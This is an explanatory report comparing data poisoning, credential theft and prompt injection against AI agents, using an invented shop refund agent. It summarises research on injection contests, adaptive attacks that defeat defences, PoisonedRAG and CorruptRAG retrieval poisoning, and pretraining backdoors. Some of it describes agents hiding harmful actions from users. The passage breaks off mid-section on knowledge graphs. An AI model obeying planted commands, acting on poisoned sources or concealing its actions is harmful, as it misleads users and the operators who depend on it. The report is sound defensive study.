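# Poisoned Data and Stolen Credentials as Attacks on AI Agents, Compared with Prompt Injection

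## How an AI agent reads, remembers and logs in

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as searching, sending email or running code. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle office paperwork. These jobs require the agent to read text that strangers may have written, and most also require it to have credentials for other systems. An attacker can therefore hide commands in the text (prompt injection), corrupt the information the agent relies on (data poisoning), or steal the credentials and use them directly (credential theft).

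Poisoned data, stolen credentials and prompt injection can all lead to the same loss, such as a payment that nobody should have made. But they work differently, so a defence against one can be useless against another.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for example, by calling a function that the model picked) and includes the result in the next prompt. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) calls the software around the model "scaffolding". The model only produces text, so the scaffolding does all the work of fetching and saving data, calling functions and making payments.

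### A refund, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop for kitchen equipment runs a customer-service agent that can look up the refund policy, read a customer's record and issue refunds through a payment service. A customer writes that the $80 blender she bought 40 days ago arrived with a cracked jug, and she asks for her money back.

The scaffolding first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. The developer's instructions to be polite and follow the refund policy go at the top, followed by the customer's message.

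The model's training data did not include this shop's policy, and pasting every document the shop owns into every conversation would be slow and expensive. So the agent uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): it fetches documents relevant to the request and adds them to the context before the model answers. The collection it fetches from is the knowledge base. In advance, software cuts those documents into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the customer's message arrives, the software turns that into numbers too. The retriever, the component that does the matching, scores passages by how close their numbers lie to those of the message and returns the k best, where k is often a handful. (Many systems also match keywords, or run a second, slower scoring pass over the top results.)

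A high score means only that a passage resembles the question; the passage may still be false, out of date, or written by someone with no authority over refunds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the process into six stages: outside sources, indexing, retrieval, assembly of the context, generation of the answer, and the final response with any repair that follows. They point out that an attacker who manipulates the outside content does not need to touch the model or the visible prompt.

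For the blender, retrieval correctly finds the relevant passage of the returns policy, which allows 30 days for unwanted goods and 60 days for goods that arrive damaged.

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so an agent that seems to remember a customer is reading notes. The scaffolding saves a line or two at the end of a session (this customer prefers email; a parcel came late in March) and pastes them into the context of a later one. The customer's record, with the order date, price and payment reference, is in a database. To get it, the model writes the name of a lookup tool and the customer's number, and the scaffolding runs the lookup and adds the answer to the context.

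By this point the context holds text from the developer, the shop's policy team, the customer, an earlier run of the agent, and anyone who has typed into the customer database. The model receives it all as one sequence. The scaffolding can label the parts, but according to NIST, generative models combine the data and instruction channels, so nothing forces the model to treat a labelled part as mere data.

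Once the policy and the order are in the context, the model again picks a tool and writes a refund request with the order number and the amount, $80. The scaffolding checks that the request has the right form and is for less than $200 (anything larger goes to a member of staff), then calls the payment service. The service sends back a confirmation, which is also added to the context, and the model writes the customer a reply. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

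### What the payment service checks

Another company runs the payment service, and its systems have no access to the conversation. They receive only a request to refund $80 with a credential attached. A credential is a password, key, cookie or token that proves to a service who is calling. Agents mostly use bearer tokens, long strings of characters that the scaffolding sends with each request. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, from any machine. A key-bound token is harder to misuse because it works only with a separate private key that stays with the rightful client.

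Each token has a scope, the list of actions and resources it permits. The shop's token might let its holder read payments and create refunds, but not change the bank account that receives the shop's income. Scopes are coarse, though. A token that permits refunds allows an $80 refund for an undamaged blender as well as a cracked one, because the rule about damaged goods is in the shop's documents, not in the payment service.

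Some tokens come from a settings page, where a developer generates a key and copies it into the agent's software. When an agent is to act in somebody's account, the usual arrangement is an OAuth grant: a user's permission for one application to act in another on the user's behalf. Suppose the shop's manager connects the agent to the payment account. The agent's software sends his browser to the payment service, where he logs in, reads the list of scopes and approves it. The service issues a one-time code, and the software trades the code for two tokens. The access token goes with every request and typically expires within minutes or hours. The refresh token lasts much longer, and its only use is to obtain fresh access tokens without bothering the manager again. (Many services also demand a secret belonging to the application before they will honour it.)

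The scheme is attractive because the manager's password never passes through the agent. But at many services, the grant keeps working after a password change, until it expires or someone revokes it.

The scaffolding can attach the token after the model has picked the tool, so the model never needs to receive the token. *Development-time threats*, from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, similarly advises keeping credentials in a secret manager, a protected store that releases them only to approved programs, and out of any configuration the agent can read. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* also advises developers to ask what the model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, "and with whose privileges". In the shop, the customer's message goes straight into a program that has the right to move the shop's money, although she has no such right herself.

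### Three points of attack

**Prompt injection** is an attack in which an attacker's text acts as a command to the model. Any text that enters the model's context can carry the command. In the direct form, the attacker types the command to the agent, as when a customer tells it in the chat window to disregard the policy. In the indirect form, the command is in content that the agent will read while working, such as a help page, a product review or a PDF attached to a complaint.

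In this report, **data poisoning** means corrupting stored or retrieved information so that the agent acts on false or slanted content. An attacker can corrupt anything the agent consults, including the knowledge base, the customer record, and the agent's own saved notes. Corrupting the saved notes is called memory poisoning. For instance, someone with editing rights to the shop's help pages changes the refund window from 60 days to 600. The page contains no command, but the agent looks up the policy, follows it as its developer intended, and refunds a blender bought last year.

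**Credential theft** exploits the agent's login and doesn't require the attacker to influence the model. For example, an attacker might find the payment token in a log file and use it to send refund requests from another computer. The developer's instructions, the returns policy and the $200 limit exist only on the agent's side, so they don't stop requests that bypass the agent.

The three attacks therefore differ in whether the attacker's material works as a command (prompt injection), false information (data poisoning) or proof of identity (credential theft). Its location is a less reliable guide, because the same help page can hold a command or a false statement. After an injection or a poisoning, the agent itself sends the refund request to the payment service from its usual machine, using its own valid token. After a theft, the token is just as valid, but the request usually comes from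 somewhere else.

### Why the names overlap

Published usage is much messier than this, partly because a planted document can carry a command, a falsehood or both. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques against AI systems, allows for both in its definitions. Under its *RAG Poisoning*, the planted content may be false or misleading information and may also include prompt injections. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* has nearly the same wording for content that reaches an agent through a tool. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* even covers an attacker who prompts a model to save instructions or preferences to memory. MITRE therefore uses "poisoning" to describe where the attacker's material ends up, regardless of what it does there.

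Xu and colleagues also sort attacks by place, assigning each to the first point in the retrieval process at which the attacker acts. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 42 fall under poisoning before retrieval and one under exploiting text after retrieval. Several of the 42, including Phantom and ConfusedPilot, plant documents that carry commands, and they count as poisoning because the planting came first. The count of one therefore understates the research on commands in retrieved text.

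PoisonedRAG is a well-known attack that plants passages in a knowledge base to change the answer to a chosen question. Xu and colleagues call it knowledge poisoning, but NIST's taxonomy classifies it as indirect prompt injection, which it defines by the attacker's control over resources the model will read. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents a later attack of the same family and distinguishes it from prompt injection by its effect. It describes the planted text as "declarative misinformation", with a goal "related to, but distinct from" that of prompt injection.

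*Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer* (2025) also separates altered facts from injected directives, but it puts training data and retrieved documents into one class. It adds a third case, in which an attacker rewrites a source to sound overly tentative or dogmatic without changing the facts. By the definition above, this is slanted content and so data poisoning. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) gives "prompt poisoning" as another common name for prompt injection, which makes the two attacks easier to confuse.

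OWASP has separate entries for these attacks, but their contents overlap. Its list of agent risks (2025) has one entry for hijacking an agent's goal, one for poisoning its memory and context, and one for abuse of identity and privilege, which includes leaked credentials. Yet OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of the memory entry, describes the result of a flaw in the coding agent Claude Code as "persistent prompt injection". OWASP's separate list for language-model applications includes *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, which defines data poisoning as manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. In one of its example scenarios, an attacker uses prompt injection to insert misleading data. The 2026 edition of that list still has separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in embeddings,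 according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

NIST uses "data poisoning" to mean tampering with the material a model learns from. Its January 2026 request for information distinguishes models "compromised by data poisoning" from models that encounter hostile data in use, as in indirect prompt injection. The altered help page would fall under hostile data. The accompanying announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, lists poisoned models as an example of insecure ones. The request covers stolen tokens only briefly, because it sets aside "exploitable vulnerabilities in authentication mechanisms" as a risk that agents share with other software.

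Training-data poisoning changes the model itself, so deleting the bad documents afterwards does not undo it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain a 4-billion-parameter model, then turned it into a command-line agent using only clean data. When a request contained an ordinary-looking kind of file path, the agent produced the attackers' command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant.

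Poisoning a knowledge base does not change the model itself. If the shop corrects its help page, the agent will give the next customer the right policy, unless the agent's notes contain a copy of the false one.

The rest of this report names attacks by their effect, even where a source uses a different label. A false statement in the agent's notes is memory poisoning, and a command in the same notes is a prompt injection that persists. A help page that contains both a false refund window and a command counts as both attacks, and the shop has to deal with each. Software that looks for commands may well catch the command, but, as Xu and colleagues note, detecting prompt injection does not by itself prevent the poisoning of a document collection. A false entry such as "Damaged goods: 600 days" contains no command to detect, because it is an ordinary line of policy with a wrong number in it.

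## How prompt injection turns text into commands

Suppose someone posts a review of the shop's $80 blender that includes an instruction for any AI agent reading the page to issue a refund. A shopper would ignore it. But the agent fetches reviews to answer product questions, so the instruction enters its context alongside the developer's instructions and the customer's message, and the model may act on it.

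A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts the whole context into one long sequence of them, and the model predicts which token is likely to come next, over and over, until it has produced a reply or a request for a tool. Developers train the model so that the likely continuation of an instruction is to carry it out. An agent would be useless without that training, but the training applies to the line in the review as well as to the developer's own text. The scaffolding's labels don't prevent this, because they are only more tokens in the same sequence. (A related attack, agent data injection, makes untrusted text look like trusted data, such as a sender's name, and needs no command.)

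### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, a problem security engineers have already solved. Many programs query their databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types SQL into the box for a surname can make the database run it. Attackers have used SQL injection for nearly 30 years to copy or alter entire databases.

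The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blanks, so it treats the input as a value even if the input looks like SQL.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models do not separate instructions from data as databases do. A database engine runs commands and stores values as different operations, so a defence can keep them apart. A model has only one operation, which is predicting the next token. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions over data, or mark which parts are data, but the underlying technology still does not make that distinction.

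The post instead suggests a comparison with the confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. The shop's agent fits this description well because it can issue refunds and the reviewer cannot. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can do when one does. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

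The post also cites the history of SQL injection as a warning. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had defenses against it. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and a similar wave of attacks could follow.

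This argument is persuasive about whether prevention can be guaranteed, because nobody has an equivalent of the parameterised query that works inside the model. David C still hedges, writing that there is "a good chance" that no proper fix will ever come. The argument leaves open how rare successful injections can become, which has to be measured.

### From the chat window to the web page

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in a September 2022 blog post, by analogy with SQL injection. At that time, the target was usually a simple application built on a model such as GPT-3, and the attacker was usually the person typing into it. Developers added short prohibitions to their prompts, but attackers soon learned to override them with their own instructions.

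Greshake and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and the agent's operator is usually the victim. In an indirect injection, the attacker can be anyone able to send an email or post a comment, and the victim is often the user. Researchers have since demonstrated indirect injection in many commercial products. They have also hidden commands in images and built worms that spread from one agent to another.

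### A competition to break 13 models

Some of the best public evidence on how often indirect injection works comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan first ran in late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several model developers helped with it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts), and every model failed at least once.

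Each of the 41 scenarios began in the middle of an ordinary job. Some agents used tools for shopping, health care or finance, some wrote code, and some operated a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. The participant's goal is to make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attempt normally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a judging model scored the final answer. (Nine of the scenarios used just one of these checks.)

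Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Kimi K2's rate was 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was the highest at 8.5%. Excluding four pilot scenarios, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. General ability does not explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Across all the models, the correlation between that score and the attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more.

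In some respects these rates overstate the danger to an agent in ordinary use. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess or find out these details. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters normally placed in front of their models, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. In a later test, 30% of a set of saved attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning on, and 35% with it off. The researchers therefore describe their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

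In other respects the rates are too low. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is a share of all attempts, including failures by people still looking for an attack that worked. But when the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half succeeded again.

The concealment rule also excludes some harmful actions from the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the judge's concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's answer met the criteria in 23.7% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. When an answer didn't meet the criteria, it gave the user some sign of trouble, but the action had already happened.

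The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had originally broken Qwen worked on Opus. A text that breaks the strongest model is therefore useful against many agents. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

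Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 tactics, and 24 of these had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, so no particular wording stood out as the one to block. A typical attempt combined about four tactics, which blurs the differences between them. The similar rates support David C's advice to be wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways.

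Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty, with large prizes, for indirect injections against agents as companies deploy them.

### What developers reported in 2026

The models in the first competition are now at least a generation old. The main figures for newer models come from system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that developers publish with a model.

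Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt injection results by setting and number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the model in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

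If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker's overall chance would pass 78.6% on the eighth try, because 1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ is about 0.79. The actual success rate rose far more slowly, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others, and about a fifth had not been broken when testing ended. The success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and anyone who can send the shop one email can usually send 200.

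Later Claude models did better, at least on some tests. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June card, reported that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Both rates are higher than the 0% for the older Opus 4.6, which suggests that the later test was harder, so the three rates don't form a trend. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, had the best result up to then on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But on its tests of malicious attacks against agents as a whole, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to the models just before it.

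By OpenAI's figures, its models fail more often against indirect prompt injection than against direct. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for GPT-5.6 when the attack came through the chat and higher rates when it came through tools or outside content. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means that one in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about one in 35 indirect attacks.

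A likely reason for the gap is that a direct command arrives in the user's part of the context, which the model has learned to rank below the developer's, while an indirect command arrives in material the model has to use. The shop's help page may legitimately include the sentence "Send damaged goods to the Leeds warehouse", and an agent that ignored everything phrased as an instruction could not do its job. It has to work out which instructions in a document are information for the customer and which are meant to steer the agent.

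Developers use different tests, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking GPT-6 Sol against Fable 5. A model with a low attack success rate on one test may also still fail a harder one. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports that its attacks succeeded on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark had broken.

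### Training and filters against adaptive attackers

Two defences aim specifically at prompt injection. One, often called the instruction hierarchy, is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's text ranks above the user's, which ranks above anything a tool returns. Developers show the model many contexts with planted commands and reward it for following the higher-ranking source. The other defence is a classifier, usually a much smaller model, that scans incoming text and blocks what looks like an injection. It is easy to add because the main model stays as it is. Some developers rely on prompting alone, marking off the untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it to keep the model on task.

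In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published defences, ten of which are meant to stop prompt injection. They argued that people who propose defences mostly test them on fixed lists of old attacks, although a real attacker would study the defence first. So they used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In the automated versions, a program proposes a text, gets feedback on how close it came to succeeding, and revises it. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

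Adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case tested. Attack success rates against two prompting defences rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. Attacks got past three classifiers, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a subset where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

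The classifiers had difficulty because many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, such as a company policy requiring one extra step before a task is complete. A classifier that caught those would also have to flag a great many genuine policies.

The attackers did have advantages. Their automated search received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which a company doesn't have to reveal, and they set no limit on computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, not what it would cost a criminal. They still recommend classifiers as one layer of protection, because classifiers are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

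The failure rates of 96% and 0.5% for trained models differ partly because the two studies counted different things. An automated search gets many tries at each task and counts as a success if it ends with a text that works, whereas the competition counted every try. The models also differ, and training clearly matters. The same pool of competitors, working with anonymised models, succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5. Training can make an attacker work much harder, but it does not give the kind of assurance that a parameterised query gives.

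Developers have not claimed to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI reported that nearly 3% of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded, and Anthropic reported that more than half of the computer-use cases for Opus 4.6 were breached after 200 attempts, even with safeguards. Developers have, however, changed how they test their models. Anthropic now reports results against adaptive attacks, and several developers sponsor contests in which outsiders attack their models. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, conclude that training needs support from designs outside the model that restrict what untrusted text can influence.

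### Access, traces and duration

An attacker needs access to the chat window for a direct injection, or a place to write that the agent will later read for an indirect one, such as a review, an email or a comment in a code repository. Neither form requires a password or any access to the shop's systems. The agent must also be able to do something useful to the attacker, such as issue refunds or send out a secret it can read. The attacker also needs a text that works, and finding one takes far more skill than using one that somebody else has found. The 50 most active participants in the competition accounted for about 88% of the successes.

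**What traces remain.** The command has to pass through the agent's context, so a full log will contain it. The planted text may also still be on the product page. But the payment service records only an ordinary refund, and the agent's reply to the customer may mention nothing unusual. Most agents keep a history of their tool calls, although Dziemian and colleagues consider these histories too long and complex for people to check in practice.

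David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and to investigate calls that fail. An attacker will probably need several tries, and the early ones may show up as errors. Checking failed calls will not catch an attacker who first practises on another copy of the same model. If the shop doesn't log the context and the attacker deletes the review, little evidence will remain of why the agent paid.

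**How long the effect lasts.** The command works only while it is in the context, and it does not change the model. The next conversation starts without it unless the agent fetches the review again or has copied the command into its own notes. But until someone removes the review, it can affect every agent that reads it. The command may also stop working on a new model. Of the attacks saved from the competition, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

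## How poisoned documents reach an agent through retrieval

If someone changes the refund window on the shop's help page from 60 days to 600, the change matters only if the retriever picks that page and the model then uses the figure. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) turned these two requirements into conditions that a planted document has to meet, and used them to build the attack that researchers still compare new ones with.

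### The retrieval and generation conditions

Let Q be a customer's question and T a passage in the knowledge base. The retriever's similarity score compares their embeddings:

s(Q, T) = sim(embedding of Q, embedding of T)

A common choice for "sim" is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Call the k highest-scoring passages Topₖ(Q). A planted passage P meets the **retrieval condition** if

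P ∈ Topₖ(Q)

Leaving ties aside, this means that fewer than k other passages score higher than P.

If A* is the answer that the attacker wants the model to give from those k passages, the **generation condition** is

Model(Q, Topₖ(Q)) = A*

Zou and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the model must give the answer A* when passage P is the only one it receives. A text that passes this test is more likely to work when it is retrieved alongside other passages, but the model may still not give A* if genuine passages contradict it.

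A poisoned text rarely works unless it is close in meaning to the question and also states the wrong answer plausibly. Zou and colleagues planted texts that matched the question closely but contained no false answer. The retriever picked these texts every time, but the attack succeeded on only 3% of questions. They also tried strings of characters tuned to push the model towards the wrong answer. The retriever never picked those, and the attack succeeded on 2% of questions.

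### Five texts in a million

Suppose a large retailer has a knowledge base of one million passages, and its retriever returns the five that score highest for each question. A customer asks how long she has to return a damaged blender. The best genuine passage scores 0.84, but an attacker has planted five passages about damaged blenders that all score 0.86 or higher. The retriever returns only the attacker's passages, even though they make up 0.0005% of the knowledge base.

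Suppose the retailer adds nine million passages about toasters, tax and staff holidays. The attacker's share of the base falls to a tenth of what it was, but the top five passages stay the same, because the new ones score perhaps 0.2 on a question about returning blenders. A bigger base would help only if some of the new passages scored above 0.86 on this question.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on their standard knowledge base of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and it succeeded on 97% of the target questions. With a base of 21 million passages, it succeeded on 95%.

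The attack is also hard to notice because it rarely affects unrelated questions. The planted texts were retrieved for fewer than 1% of 1,000 such questions and changed at most 0.4% of the answers. A retailer that tests its agent weekly with a general list of questions would probably find nothing wrong.

### What PoisonedRAG assumes about the attacker

PoisonedRAG assumes an attacker whose only real power is to add five texts to the knowledge base for each answer he wants to corrupt. He cannot read the knowledge base, and he has no access to the model, even to ask it questions. In the black-box version he also knows nothing about the retriever, but in the white-box version he has a copy of it, which is realistic where a company uses a public one.

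Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three standard collections, and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. When Google's PaLM 2 answered the questions, the black-box attack succeeded on 91% to 99% of them, depending on the collection, and the white-box attack on 90% to 97%, so knowing the retriever barely helped. The attack succeeded less often, on 52% to 72% of questions, against a simple agent that searched in several steps before answering.

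Two of the assumptions favour the attacker. The first is that he knows the question. A real customer might ask about a "broken" blender or a "smashed jug", and her wording changes the scores. But when Zou and colleagues had a model reword each question before retrieval, the black-box attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. Other researchers have dropped the assumption. Xu and colleagues count 31 attack papers out of 64 that aim beyond a fixed list of questions, for instance at everything users might later ask about one company. Some of the 31 extract private data instead of planting false data.

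The second assumption is more important. With five planted texts and k = 5, the attacker can supply everything the model reads, as in the blender example. The model then has no genuine passage to compare with the false ones and can be expected to repeat them. When Zou and colleagues raised k to 50, so that about nine in ten retrieved passages were clean, the attack's success rate on one collection fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high given that only about a tenth of the passages were planted, but the drop suggests that the headline figures depend heavily on how much genuine material reaches the model.

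### When genuine passages compete

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same tests on 13 published attacks. They used GPT-4o-mini as the model, retrieved five texts per question (k = 5), and took 100 target questions from each of five collections.

When Zhang and colleagues repeated PoisonedRAG's black-box attack, it succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues had reported. They could not repeat the attack exactly because PaLM 2 was no longer available. Much of the difference came from the model that wrote the planted texts. GPT-4o-mini often failed to produce a convincing falsehood, and success rose to 84% when they used the stronger GPT-4.1 instead. Attackers can thus expect better planted texts as models improve,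 even without a new technique.

Zhang and colleagues got a more useful result by adding correct information. For most questions, the original collection returned only one correct passage in the top five. They added five more correct passages for each target question, 500 in all, which enlarged a base of 2.7 million by about 0.02%. The success rate of PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues' attack, fell from 62% to 11%. With 30 extra passages per question, it fell to 3%. By contrast, an eightfold increase in the size of the base had made almost no difference to the attack.

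A company should expect a somewhat smaller effect from writing more help pages, because Zhang and colleagues tailored the added passages to the target questions so that they would rank highly, and a company can't foresee every question. The added passages also worked less well against some attacks than against PoisonedRAG. The strongest attack, a version of CorruptRAG, still succeeded on 50% of questions with five correct passages added and on 20% with 30.

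In the same benchmark, when the attacker knew the retriever, texts containing a command succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets, and texts containing only a falsehood succeeded on 64%. Five extra correct passages cut these rates to 14% and 15%. A command may be more effective than a falsehood once the model reads it, but the retriever still has to select the text containing it.

Many commercial systems run their top results through a reranker, which reads the question and each passage together instead of comparing embeddings. This makes it easier to detect a passage that resembles the question but is incoherent. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested older attacks with and without rerankers trained only on harmless documents. One reranker reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of planted commands from 67.2% to 2.4%.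 The success rate of a cruder version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%.

The figure for plain false passages fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%, because they contained nothing added to raise their rank that the reranker could counter. Yang and colleagues also included a step that cancels the advantage of texts that imitate the question, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. Attackers who design for a reranker do better, as the paper's title implies. Even so, tests without a reranker overstate how well the older attacks would work on a commercial system.

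### One planted text against four designs

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one poisoned text per question. This makes it usable by an attacker who can add one document but not five. The text is worded to discredit sources that contradict it. In the original tests, CorruptRAG's two versions succeeded on 95% and 97% of the targeted questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

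Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested whether the design of the system around the model affects these rates. The experiment used GPT-5-mini throughout, with 921 questions, 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and one planted text per question. Korn kept only questions for which normal retrieval found a correct passage in the top ten, so the model nearly always had correct information to compare with the false text.

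The plain design retrieves ten passages once, then answers. The agentic design lets the model search again with different words and open individual documents. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage, argue for several rounds, and pass the transcript to another copy that writes the answer. In the recursive design, the model writes code to look through every passage of every relevant article, typically about 2,600 in total, and hands parts of the work to other copies of itself.

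| Design | Correct with no attack | Fooled by CorruptRAG | Fooled by an ordinary false text, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The last two columns count only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack. In the plain design, one false passage among ten overrode the genuine ones about four times in five, so an attacker does not need to fill the context if the text is persuasive enough.

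The ordinary false text was a plausible but false passage with no tuning. Korn used it to stand in for honest errors, such as an outdated policy that nobody deleted. The retriever still picked it for about 61.5% of questions in the three designs that use the top ten passages. So a false passage on the right subject will often meet the retrieval condition without tuning, and its writer doesn't need to know about embeddings.

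CorruptRAG did better than the ordinary text at both stages. In the plain design, its success rate was 50.2 percentage points higher. Korn attributes 18.0 of those points to better ranking and 32.2 to more persuasive wording. In the agentic design, wording accounted for 30.2 points of the 34.5-point difference. Repeated searching helps the model find other sources, but it is weaker protection against a text that attacks the credibility of those sources. When the agentic design gave the wrong answer, it repeated some of the planted text's disparaging language 63% of the time, compared with 34% for the plain design.

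The recursive design did best, but the reason is unclear. Its one false passage was among about 2,600 others instead of nine, and Korn's experiment can't separate the effect of that dilution from that of better reasoning. The recursive design also took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for the plain design and 11.0 for the agentic one. The debate design gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Korn's version differed from the original, so its figures are poor evidence about debate in general.

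The study used one model and short factual questions. Questions with very short answers were the most likely to fail in all four designs. Refund windows, account numbers and prices are answers of that kind.

### Knowledge graphs

Some systems store information as a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things (people, products, functions in a program) and whose links are the relations between them. Graphs change the condition a poisoned document must meet to be retrieved, and researchers have tested two different kinds of graph.

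In the first kind, called GraphRAG, a language model extracts the nodes and links from the company's documents. The system groups related nodes into clusters and summarises each one. When a question comes in, a "local" search looks for individual nodes and links that match it, and a "global" search looks for clusters whose summaries match. The model that answers the question works from this restructured material, which may not contain the attacker's original wording.

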